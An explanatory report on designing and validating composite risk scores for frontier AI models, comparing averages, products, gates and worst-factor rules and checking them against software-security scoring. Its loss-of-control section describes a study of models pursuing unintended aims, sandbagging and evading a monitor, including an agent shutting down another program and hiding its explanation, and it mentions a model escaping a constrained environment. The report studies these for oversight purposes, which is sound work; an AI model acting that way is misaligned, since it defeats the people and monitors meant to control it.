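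The rate of exchange also depends on how the scorer built each scale, which has nothing to do with how important each factor is. On the logarithmic cyber scale that starts at 15 minutes, each doubling of task length adds 1.6 points if the scale ends at 20 hours, but 1.1 if it ends at 160 hours. With the same weights of 0.4 for cyber and 0.2 for control, a developer whose model doubled its task length would have to improve control by 3.2 points on the shorter scale, or 2.1 on the longer one, to keep its composite score unchanged.

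Munda and Nardo recommend getting weights by asking assessors directly about trade-offs between factors. For example, if a model's capability rises from 5 to 6, how far must its control weakness fall to keep the overall risk the same? Three comparisons of this kind, together with the rule that the weights sum to 1, determine all four weights. An assessor who answered "two points" for control, governance and dependency would get a weight of 0.4 for capability and 0.2 for each of the others. The method is demanding and requires scores with no uncertainty, but a governance score based on a panel's judgment is quite uncertain.

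The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that weighting every factor equally is still a choice of weights, and that it may disguise a lack of evidence for any other choice. The handbook also shows how much the choice can matter by ranking 23 countries on technological achievement with five methods of setting weights. Finland comes first or ties for first under all five, but Norway ranges from 5th to 16th on the same data.

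Weights inside weights are harder to follow. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets out a rubric in which risk identification makes up 25% of a developer's rating. Known risks account for 40% of that quarter, and half of the 40% depends on whether the developer covers the risks in the published literature. This one criterion therefore determines

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%

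of the whole rating. The search for unknown risks gets 20% of the quarter, which is also 5%. Reading the literature well therefore earns as much as everything a company does to find dangers that nobody has described yet, including work by its own testers and by outsiders. Nobody would notice this equivalence from the percentages on the page, because they belong to different levels of the rubric.

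The results also show how better marks on some criteria can compensate for a low mark on another. Meta had the highest risk identification score of the five companies, 33%, despite getting 0% for its search for unknown risks.

Subtraction has the same effect as averaging. In the fragility score from The Fault Line's *Systemic Risk Monitor for Frontier AI Labs*, a long-term supply contract can cancel a point for harm to society, even though the contract doesn't reduce that harm.

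### Geometric means and products

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, the fourth root if there are four scores. Its main advantage is that a high score compensates less for low ones than it would in an ordinary average. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives the uneven country a strong reason to improve its low scores. Raising one of its 1s to 2 would increase its composite by 19%, while the balanced country would gain 4% by raising a 6 to 7.

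This works when high scores are good. On a risk scale it has the opposite effect, because a geometric mean is pulled towards the lowest scores, which are the model's strengths. R gets 3.7, the lowest risk score of the three, because its dependency score of 1 pulls down two scores of 8. If its dependency score fell to 0, the composite would also be 0, indicating no risk even though the model is badly protected and its developer is careless.

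To fix this, the scorer first subtracts each risk score from 10 to get a safety score, then takes the geometric mean of the safety scores and subtracts that mean from 10. P then gets 6.1, Q 5.0 and R 6.0. Q goes from the worst of the three to the best, and the formula penalises weaknesses as intended.

Another option is to square the four risk scores, average the squares and take the square root, so that large numbers count for more. This gives 5.7 for P, 5.0 for Q and 5.9 for R. Using the tenth power and tenth root instead gives 7.8 for P, 5.0 for Q and 7.5 for R. R is worst with squares because it has two bad scores, while P is worst with tenth powers because it has the highest single score. Both formulas are power means, a family that also includes the ordinary average and the geometric mean. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) note that power means still allow compensation, so a higher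 power makes a bad score harder to offset, but not impossible.

A plain product is the right rule when harm requires every factor at once, as in the causal chain of an attempt, a capable model and failed safeguards. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, uses one to estimate how far the damage could spread if a model that a developer uses internally turned out to be misaligned:

effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

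Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that the model matches the most autonomous, or the most widely deployed, model in the industry. Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with broad access to tools. About 400 researchers use it, and it can also write to a system that feeds the company's products, so its reach is higher than the number of users suggests. Its score is

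3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

The weakness of multiplying the factors is that one value near zero makes the whole score very low, however high the others are. A very powerful model in a sealed test environment would have almost no reach, so it would score very low. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum value, or floor, on reach for any model above a capability threshold, because reach can grow quickly once staff connect a model to other systems. Mehta does not give a figure for the floor. If the agent's reach were 0.001, its score would be 2.1 × 10^23, and a floor of 0.05 would make it 50 times higher. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that escaped a constrained environment suggests another reason for a floor, which is that containment may fail.

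When a factor is uncertain, Mehta uses the upper end of its range. The imaginary developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the agent's autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85 and its reach from 0.10 to 0.25. Using the upper end of both ranges gives 6.4 × 10^25. This puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25 in Mehta's illustration, though the central estimate would have put it below that threshold. A developer that wants a lower score has to disclose more. However, the rule overstates the risk of most secretive developers, since autonomy and reach will seldom both be at the top of their ranges.

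Because the scales are relative, a model's score can also fall without the model becoming any safer. If another company doubled the reach of the industry's most widely deployed model, this agent's reach would fall from 0.15 to 0.075 and its score would halve. Mehta intends the scales to move with the industry, which makes sense for finding the models that need most attention but makes the score a poor guide to whether the risk from one model is growing. Mehta concedes that a critic could call the scheme "estimates layered on estimates" that offer false assurance, and proposes exercises to test it before anyone relies on the numbers.

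### A score for AI agents in finance

Some formulas mix sums and products. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, rate the AI agents that a financial institution runs:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score.

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score counts the agent's tools and gives the dangerous ones more weight. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, while one that can do something irreversible, such as sending a wire transfer, adds 5. The maximum tool score is 20, which makes the maximum risk 38. Agents with a risk of 28.5 or above go into Tier 1, the strictest tier. Those from 15.2 up to 28.5 go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3.

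The cap limits how much an agent's tool count can raise its score. AG-17, a document-indexing agent in the simulated inventory, has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools. Adding impact × autonomy to an uncapped tool score would give 2 + 30 = 32, almost as high as the scores of some agents that can do serious damage. With the cap and the weights, AG-17 scores 9.2 and goes into Tier 3. Tools can add at most 8 points, so no agent can reach a stricter tier through tools alone.

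But the cap also hides differences. An agent with four tools for irreversible actions gets the maximum of 20, the same as AG-17 with its 60 read-only tools, so the formula relies on the impact rating to distinguish them.

The product also lets low scores offset high ones to a surprising degree. If a person approves every action, an agent with the maximum impact of 10 and the maximum tool score has a risk of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in Tier 3, the most lenient. That is reasonable if the person checks each action properly. But if they approve hundreds of requests a day without reading them, an agent that could make ruinous trades would get the lightest scrutiny. A scorer could fix this by requiring Tier 2 or stricter for any agent with an impact of 9 or 10.

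### Worst-factor rules

A worst-factor rule uses the highest risk score as the combined score, so P gets 9, R gets 8 and Q gets 5. Low scores on other factors can't offset a high one, and improvement on any factor except the worst doesn't change the result. R, which has two scores of 8, gets the same combined score as a model with one 8 and three zeros.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to get the benefits of both an average and a worst-factor rule. Their framework rates an organisation's AI agents on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, data sensitivity and how easily someone could undo the agent's actions. Each dimension gets 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. The framework keeps the highest rating alongside the average so that one serious risk cannot disappear among several minor ones:

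- An agent is low-risk if every dimension is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- It is medium-risk if its highest dimension is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- It is high-risk if any dimension is 3, or if it has the highest of five levels of autonomy, which the framework assesses separately.

An agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 averages only 1.17 but is high-risk. One with twelve 2s averages 2.0 and is medium-risk.

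If read literally, Liu and colleagues' rules mean that the average never affects the tier, although they say it helps separate low from medium risk. If every dimension is rated 1, the average must also be 1, and if any dimension is rated 2 or 3, the highest rating determines the tier. The average could still help an organisation decide which of its high-risk agents to review first.

A worst-factor rule over many dimensions puts most systems in the top tier. If each of twelve dimensions independently had a 20% chance of a 3, the top rating, 93% of agents would be high-risk. With four dimensions, 59% would be. Long-term memory is enough to earn a 3, so a note-taking assistant that remembers past conversations would share a tier with an agent that can carry out financial transactions. A worst-factor rule is better suited to a few broad factors, or to a scale on which the top rating is rare.

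### Gates

A gate is a condition that a model has to meet whatever its other scores are. Suppose the scorer fails any model whose control or governance weakness exceeds 7. R fails, while P and Q pass. The scorer can still use an average to compare P and Q.

This gate stops the least capable of the three models. If R can do little harm, a better gate would link the requirement to capability, as many developers' policies do. For example, a model that scores 7 or more on capability might need a control weakness of 3 or less. P meets this requirement with a 2, and the requirement doesn't apply to Q or R. If P's filters became easier to break and its control weakness rose to 4, P would fail the gate, but its equally weighted average would rise only from 5.0 to 5.5, which few readers would notice.

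The main drawback of a gate is that, unlike an average, it can turn a tiny difference in a score into the difference between passing and failing. A model with a control weakness of 3.0 passes and one with 3.1 fails, though the difference may be smaller than the measurement error.

Mehta uses gates alongside compute-at-risk, and a low compute-at-risk can't make up for failing one. In the illustration, a model in the strictest tier also needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing and a score of at least 0.75 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. The research agent has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so it fails both. It must lose access to the system that feeds the company's products until an independent audit, and the developer can't give it more users or tools in the meantime.

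Compensation can return inside a gate, however. Testers had spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but Mehta gives less weight to those who are less independent or have less access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
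| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Because the table ends in a sum, the developer could reach 1,000 with about 1,370 more hours from its own team and no further outside testing. Mehta's suggestion to discount hours that duplicate earlier testing would help, but a separate minimum for independent hours would solve the problem completely.

Narayanan and Nagaraj separate an agent's risk score from the gate that decides whether it can run. An agent's tier reflects how much harm it could do, and a high tier doesn't stop it from running. The gate reflects whether the agent can be trusted today, and blocks it if another agent it relies on, directly or through a chain, has failed its tests. In their simulation of 17 agents, the one that carries out trades fails and the gate blocks six others. These include a report formatter with a risk score of 4.8, while a credit-decision agent with a score of 33.8 keeps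 running because nothing it relies on has failed. A single score combining potential harm with current trustworthiness would have made the two hard to tell apart.

### Why ratings such as "high = 3" should not be averaged

Many scorers rate risks in words and then convert the words to numbers, so that low becomes 1, medium 2 and high 3. The words rank the risks but don't show how far apart they are. The conversion spaces them equally, although nobody has measured the distances.

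Suppose model X has high capability and low control weakness, while model Y is medium on both. If the scorer assigns 1, 2 and 3 to low, medium and high, both models average 2. Assigning 1, 2 and 10 preserves the order just as well, but X then averages 5.5 and Y averages 2. With 1, 9 and 10, X still averages 5.5, but Y averages 9. The arbitrary choice of numbers, not the ratings, therefore determines whether X scores as riskier than Y, the same as Y or safer.

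Multiplying such ratings has the same fault. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for likelihood with one for severity. In this example, the scorer multiplies the two:

| Rating | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Below 10% | Below $1 million |
| 2 (medium) | 10% to 50% | $1 million to $100 million |
| 3 (high) | Above 50% | Above $100 million |

In a risk matrix that multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score, a 9% chance of losing $10 billion scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a 40% chance of losing $50 million scores 2 × 2 = 4. The second risk ranks higher, even though its expected loss is $20 million and the first risk's is $900 million, 45 times as much. This kind of mistake is especially dangerous for frontier models because their worst outcomes tend to be unlikely but enormous.

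The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described these problems in an influential 2008 critique of risk matrices. eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) recounts his finding that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. In the grid above, an 11% chance of losing $1.5 million and a 49% chance of losing $99 million both rate 2 × 2, though the second has an expected loss nearly 300 times greater. eight2late adds that any scoring method that sorts values into ranges has this flaw, whether or not it uses a matrix.

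People make the compression worse by favoring a few ratings. In an analysis by Hubbard, cited by eight2late, 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. When most models get one of two adjacent ratings, an assessor who changes one rating can move a model past many others.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a later critique, argues for replacing ratings with measured quantities and probability distributions. That is the best solution where the data exist. A scorer can express an uplift study's result as a probability with a range, but would struggle to do the same for the independence of a company's board.

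The risk consultant Talbot defends matrices by quoting Cox's conclusion that they should be used with caution, "and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Talbot also complains that the one table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example of how to define consequences. Better definitions help two assessors give the same rating, but they don't justify doing arithmetic on the ratings, because they don't make the distance from low to medium equal to the distance from medium to high.

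Two of the formulas above have this weakness. The TrustX average treats a move from low to medium as equal to one from medium to high. Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply by an autonomy rating. This implies that an agent nobody reviews is exactly five times as risky as one whose every action needs approval, though the real ratio could be two or a hundred.

The scores for P, Q and R need the same check. A cyber score based on doublings of task length has a consistent unit, but its zero is arbitrary. A model that scores zero can still complete 15-minute tasks and is not harmless, so multiplying the score by anything else would be hard to justify. A panel's governance score may be only a ranking expressed in numbers. Anyone who averages the two scores must justify how much a point on one scale is worth on the other.

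Some rules depend only on the order of the ratings. A worst-factor rule gives the same result whether "high" is scored as 3 or 10, provided that "high" is equally serious for every factor. Gates can also work without numbers, for instance by failing any model whose capability is high and whose control weakness is worse than low.

Another method is to add up points for places in a ranking, but removing one entry can then change the order of the others. In one of the OECD handbook's examples, seven indicators rank four countries, with three points for each first place, two for second and one for third. Country a wins with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. If d is removed and the rest are rescored, c wins with 8, b has 7 and a has 6. The order of the three has reversed, although their order relative to each other on each indicator is unchanged. A leaderboard built this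 way could get a new leader because a poor model at the bottom dropped out.

Munda and Nardo prefer to compare models two at a time and add up the weights of the factors that favour each. In this method, weights do measure importance. With equal weights, P, Q and R tie in every comparison, since each model is better on two factors and worse on the other two. If capability has a weight of 0.4 and the other factors 0.2 each, P is the riskiest and R the safest. Weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 reverse this order, as they did with the average. Pairwise comparison removes the false arithmetic, but someone still has to judge how much each factor matters. It also ignores the size of each difference, so in a comparison with Q, P's capability score of 9 counts against it no more than a 6 would. Some sets of scores produce a circular ranking, in which X is riskier than Y, Y is riskier than Z and Z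 is riskier than X.

### Leaving the profile unmerged

A scorer can also publish the four scores as a profile and stop there, which allows no compensation.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, give a clear example of what an average can hide. Their toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on nine frontier risks. The scores are percentages, with higher numbers safer, and the overall score is their plain average. These are three of the results:

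| Model | Overall | Place | Manipulation | Sandbagging | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.9 | 1st | 1.1 | 69.3 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 2nd | 33.3 | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 | 9th | 2.2 | 86.4 | 54.4 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking came first overall but tied for last on manipulation, with a safety rate of about 1%. DeepSeek-R1 was best on sandbagging and worst on hazardous knowledge. No model led on more than two of the nine risks. A buyer who needed a model that would not manipulate people would have chosen badly by relying on the overall ranking.

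Much of Kimi-K2-Thinking's success comes from the rule used to combine its scores. A geometric mean of the same nine scores would give it 51 and move it from 1st to 11th, while GPT-4o would come first with 70. The geometric mean is suitable here because higher scores are better. Neither ranking is the true one, but readers who saw both would know to look at the separate scores.

Concordia AI publishes both a combined score and a way to compare models without combining scores. Its monitoring platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score in four domains, and combines the two in a Risk Index. In the year to its report for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index so far rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A 38% rise in the index does not mean that a biological attack became 38% more likely. Readers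 also cannot tell from the percentage alone whether models became more capable, less safe or both.

The separate scores answer that question better. Concordia AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. It also identified a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, B scores 70 and 40, and C scores 60 and 70. A is on the frontier because no model is more capable. B is on it because A, the only more capable model, is safer. C is not, because A is both more capable and less safe. Most models on Concordia AI's frontier were reasoning models.

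The frontier avoids disputes over weights because it doesn't use any. However, it doesn't rank the models on it, and it can include some that pose little danger. The least safe model is always on the frontier, even if it has very little capability, and so is the most capable model, however good its safeguards are. Adding factors makes the frontier less selective. P, Q and R would all be on a frontier drawn from the four factors, because none of them is worse than another on every factor.

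The case for a composite score is that people have to make decisions, and a reader given four numbers and no rule for combining them will combine them anyway, using weights that nobody else can see. In a more recent publication, the OECD still defends composite indexes as easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, but warns that users often misread them because they can't tell how the numbers were produced. According to the handbook, an index can be valid without a uniquely correct set of weights if its makers state their aims and show every step.

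For frontier models, a scorer can follow that advice by applying any gates first, then publishing the profile, the worst factor and the weights next to the composite. P's entry would read "5.0 with equal weights; worst factor, capability, 9", and R's would read "5.0 with equal weights; worst factors, control and governance, 8; fails the gate". A reader would know that P's safeguards have to keep working and that R's developer still has to build safeguards.

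## Testing whether the score can be trusted

Publishing the weights, the profile and any failed gates shows readers how a scorer reached a result, but not whether a model with a worse score is more dangerous. To test that, a scorer can first check whether different raters give the same scores, and then whether the ranking stays much the same under reasonable changes to the weights and gaps in the data. The next checks are whether the score predicts outcomes that weren't used to build it, and whether it still works once developers start trying to improve their scores. Rater agreement comes first because a score that depends heavily on who assigned it is unlikely to pass the later tests.

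### Agreement between raters

The simplest test is to have two people score the same models without seeing each other's work. The share of models on which they agree can mislead, because raters who give almost every model the same rating will often agree by chance. Suppose two assessors each judge the safeguards of 100 models. Each passes 85 and fails 15, and they agree on 80. If they had handed out the same numbers of passes and fails at random, they would still have agreed on

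0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

of the models. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assessors' kappa was low because they agreed mostly on passes. Each assessor failed 15 models, but only 5 of those were the same. This is a serious problem for anyone using the ratings to decide which models to hold back.

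Public ratings of AI companies seldom let readers check how closely independent raters agree. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish its panel members' separate grades, and SaferAI's internal review of its marks doesn't show how far two independent raters would differ. Even close agreement wouldn't establish that the scores are accurate, because two copies of the same automated grader may agree almost perfectly while making the same errors.

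In software security, several organisations may rate the same flaw on the CVSS severity scale. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, that one organisation rated 9.9 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated 8.8. Seven days after the flaw was published, only the 9.9 rating was available, and it put the flaw in the top 5%. By day 30 the 8.8 rating was also available. The paper's rule gave that rating priority, so the flaw dropped out of the top 5%. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

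### Changes of weight and missing data

A ranking that depends on one exact set of weights is not much use, because nobody can defend a weight of 25% against one of 30%. Two hypothetical models, with higher numbers worse, show how to find the point at which a ranking changes:

| Model | Capability | Control weakness | Governance weakness | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

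With equal weights, T scores 5.25 and S scores 5.0, so T ranks as riskier. If the scorer raises capability's weight above 31% and divides the rest equally, S ranks as riskier. Reasonable people could choose a weight on either side of 31%, so the scorer should report the two models as too close to rank. For a long list of models, a computer can draw thousands of sets of weights from the range the scorer considers reasonable and rank the models under each set. A model's rank is meaningful only if it stays within a narrow range, such as 3rd to 5th rather than 2nd to 17th.

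Missing data can matter even more than weights. If T's developer publishes nothing about its governance, T's equally weighted composite could be anywhere from 4.0 (perfect governance) to 6.5 (the worst governance on the scale). S's 5.0 falls inside that range. Many scorers would average the three factors they have, which gives T 5.3.

That shortcut gives developers a reason to withhold information. If T's governance weakness is 9, disclosing it would raise the composite to 6.25, so the developer keeps its score almost a point lower by not disclosing it. Using the top of the range, as Mehta does for uncertain factors, removes this incentive but is unfair to a small developer that has never been asked. Publishing the range avoids both problems, though it leaves some models unranked.

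### A score for loss of control

A score can pass both of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to find out whether a composite score could predict dangerous behaviour. Their score multiplies three factors, each between 0 and 1:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

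Motive is a model's tendency to pursue aims that people did not intend, capability is its ability to act on them, and evasion is its ability to do so without a monitor catching it. The researchers multiply the factors because they think loss of control requires all three. They divided the factors into 13 aspects, which they measured with 29 tasks:

| Factor | Aspects | Tasks | Example of a task |
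|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy | 10 | Take a choice the model makes consistently, attach a threat to its survival, and count how often it switches |
| Capability | Autonomy, cyber, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 8 | Have the model write attack code, then run it against the target program |
| Evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 | Ask about hazardous subjects in a supposedly monitored test and in supposedly unmonitored use, and compare accuracy |

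They averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiplied the three results. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

The team ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in sealed environments to produce outcomes against which the score's predictions could be checked. The cases covered four kinds of danger: a model expanding its own abilities without permission, attacking competing programs, pursuing hidden aims, and working with other agents to get around restrictions. Each kind had five scenarios, and each scenario had 20 versions that differed only in surface details.

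In one scenario, an agent has to train a classifier on a computer that is running out of memory because of another program. The agent fails the test only if it shuts down the other program and its explanation escapes detection by a monitor. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, serves as the monitor and, in a separate role, judges whether the agent has shut down the other program.

The correlation between the 13 models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would mean the points form a straight upward line. The team also predicted failures in individual scenarios, using only the aspects relevant to each one. The correlation across all 260 combinations of model and scenario was 0.57, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 for the four kinds of danger.

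Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is about 71% for the models' averages but only 32% for the individual combinations. The score is therefore much better at identifying which models fail most often than at predicting where a particular model will fail. Some of the difference is noise, because with 20 cases per scenario, a model with a true failure rate of 30% could easily have an observed rate between 10% and 50%.

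Thirteen models are also a small sample for the higher figure. The usual 95% interval is

tanh(atanh(0.84) ± 1.96 / √(13 − 3)) = 0.54 to 0.95,

so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or only moderate. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

A more serious problem is that the researchers built the scenarios from the same aspects as the score. Each scenario combines one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion. Two of the 29 tasks already measure whether a model can finish a risky job without a monitor catching it, which is close to the study's definition of failure. The 0.84 is good evidence that short, cheap tests can stand in for long simulations of the same behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they can predict a real loss of control, which nobody has observed.

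The simulations may also overstate what models would do unprompted. In one published example, the agent's instructions included hiding a copy of the malware before deleting the original. Huang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to curiosity, but a model that complied was at least partly following instructions.

The study doesn't report how well a simpler score would have done. Huang and colleagues argue that capability alone can't explain the results, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable but GPT-5.2 failed less often. This comparison is suggestive, but the correlations for capability alone, evasion alone and a plain average of the three factors would be more informative. For example, if evasion alone had reached a correlation of 0.80, a sample of 13 would have been too small to show that the other factors added anything.

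The score is also not a probability of failure. Even in the simulations, Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases, although no model scored above 0.17.

The models are also no longer the newest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30 on a general index of ability and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Stronger models may be better at recognising a simulation or fooling GPT-4.1, so the relationship might not hold for them. A good follow-up would score newer models, publish the predictions, and only then run the models through scenarios written by people who had not seen the 13 aspects.

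### Severity and exploitation in software security

Software security has a large record of real attacks to compare with its scores, which AI scorers lack. Many organisations used CVSS to decide what to fix first, as if it showed which flaws attackers would use. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested that use on 192,035 published flaws by checking which ones attackers tried to exploit in December 2022. They compared CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which they had helped develop to estimate the chance of an attack in the next 30 days.

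| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or higher | About 15% | 33.5% |
| Highest EPSS scores, same effort | About 15% | 90.4% |
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or higher | 7.3% | About 82% |

Fixing a random 15% of flaws would cover about 15% of the attacked ones, so CVSS did roughly twice as well as chance and EPSS six times as well. To cover about 82% of the attacked flaws, an organisation would have had to fix some 110,000 flaws using CVSS, but fewer than 14,000 using EPSS.

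EPSS does better because it uses evidence about attackers. Version 3 used 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including whether anyone had published attack code, who made the software and how old the flaw was. The team trained it on data through October 2022 and tested it on data from December, so the attacks it had to predict were not in its training data.

Its probabilities were also fairly accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Brier scores are usually low for rare events, so a fair comparison is a forecast of 4% for every flaw, which is about the share that attackers targeted that month. That forecast would have scored about 0.040.

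Developers' tests of their own systems need an outside check, and Martinuz and Ceravolo provided one in November 2026. They ranked newly published flaws by their scores 30 days after publication, selected the top 5%, and counted how many CISA listed as exploited in the following 180 days. They excluded flaws that CISA had already listed.

| Flaws published | Later listed as exploited | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Expected from a random 5% |
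|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much worse here than in the 2022 test, probably largely because the task was harder. The earlier test covered old flaws with a history of attacks, and its budget was three times as large. The 2026 result, which might suggest that CVSS had caught up, depends on how the researchers broke ties. After selecting the flaws that scored above 9.8, they had 589 places left for 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8, and they favoured those published earliest. Other choices could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 catches, so the order of the two systems could have reversed.

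For 2025, even the best possible choice would have given CVSS only 9, compared with 16 for EPSS. EPSS also led by 12 to 5 when the researchers excluded flaws that had no CVSS score. Its lead was less certain with a budget of 1% instead of 5%, where EPSS caught 8 and CVSS could have caught anywhere from 3 to 9. These results are for version 4 of EPSS, which version 5 replaced in June 2026.

The results also depended on who supplied the ratings. When the researchers kept only the National Vulnerability Database's CVSS ratings, CVSS's catches fell from 5 to 1 for 2025 and from 4 to 0 for early 2026. A user who knew only that the list relied on "CVSS" could not have known which result to expect.

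*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS estimates neither the damage an attack would do nor the effect of an organisation's own defences. A likely attack on an empty test machine may matter less than an unlikely one on a hospital's ventilators.

This limitation led some organisations to decision trees such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), SSVC uses answers to questions about severity, the likelihood of exploitation, current attacks and the system's exposure to produce a decision instead of a number. The questions depend on who is using it. A software maker considers the effect on its customers, while a company running the software considers its own exposure. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that a US directive has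 replaced federal agencies' CVSS-based rules for fixing flaws with SSVC.

A capability score, or a jailbreak severity scale modelled on CVSS, describes what could go wrong and shouldn't be read as the probability that it will. Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's live systems, and warns that most organisations never adapted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

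### Outcomes for an AI score to predict

The data would be harder to copy. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation, covering 12,243 flaws over six and a half years. There is no comparable record of severe harm from frontier models, and nobody wants to wait for enough of the worst harms to build one. If 20 models each operated for a year without a catastrophe, that record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk of up to 14% per model, so it could not be used to distinguish a score that put the risk at 5% from one that put it at 0.005%.

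A scorer can still test predictions of smaller, more frequent events. A control score should predict how many reliable jailbreaks outsiders find in the six months after release, or how often agents cheat on customers' work. A dependency score should predict how long services take to recover from an outage. Passing these tests would not prove that a score also predicts catastrophes, which may have different causes, but there would be little reason to trust a score on catastrophes if it failed them.

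Popular models attract more testers and more press, so a model with 100 million users may have more reported failures than a worse one with 10,000. The scorer would have to adjust counts of such events for use and for how hard people looked. Otherwise, a score that only predicts popularity might appear to predict danger.

Testing how well a score predicts also requires dated records. EPSS gave CVE-2025-68613 a 3.5% chance of exploitation seven days after publication and 63.8% at day 30. Someone who looked up only the later figure would think that EPSS had rated the risk as high from the start. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided this error by reconstructing each score as it stood on the day of the decision. If an AI leaderboard updates a model's score after an incident and doesn't keep the old one, its predictions will look more accurate than they were.

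### Banks' risk weights

Even a score that predicts well may stop doing so once money depends on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Bank regulation shows how this can happen. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their loans and other assets, with riskier ones weighted more heavily. Regulators publish standard weights, but large banks can get permission to estimate risk with their own models. Lower estimates reduce the capital a bank must hold, which gives it a reason to prefer models that make its loans look safe.

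Banks' estimates for similar assets varied so much that outsiders struggled to compare them. This made the results hard to trust, though it didn't prove manipulation, since honest experts can also disagree. In its 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee added an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans, the standard method weights them at 100%, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets:

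| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | $100 billion | $8 billion |
| The bank's own model, without a floor | $40 billion | $3.2 billion |
| The bank's own model, with the floor | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

The floor more than halves what the bank can save by using its own model, and once the bank reaches the floor, a more optimistic model saves nothing more. But the floor treats a bank with an accurate model and very safe loans the same as one that has skewed its estimates.

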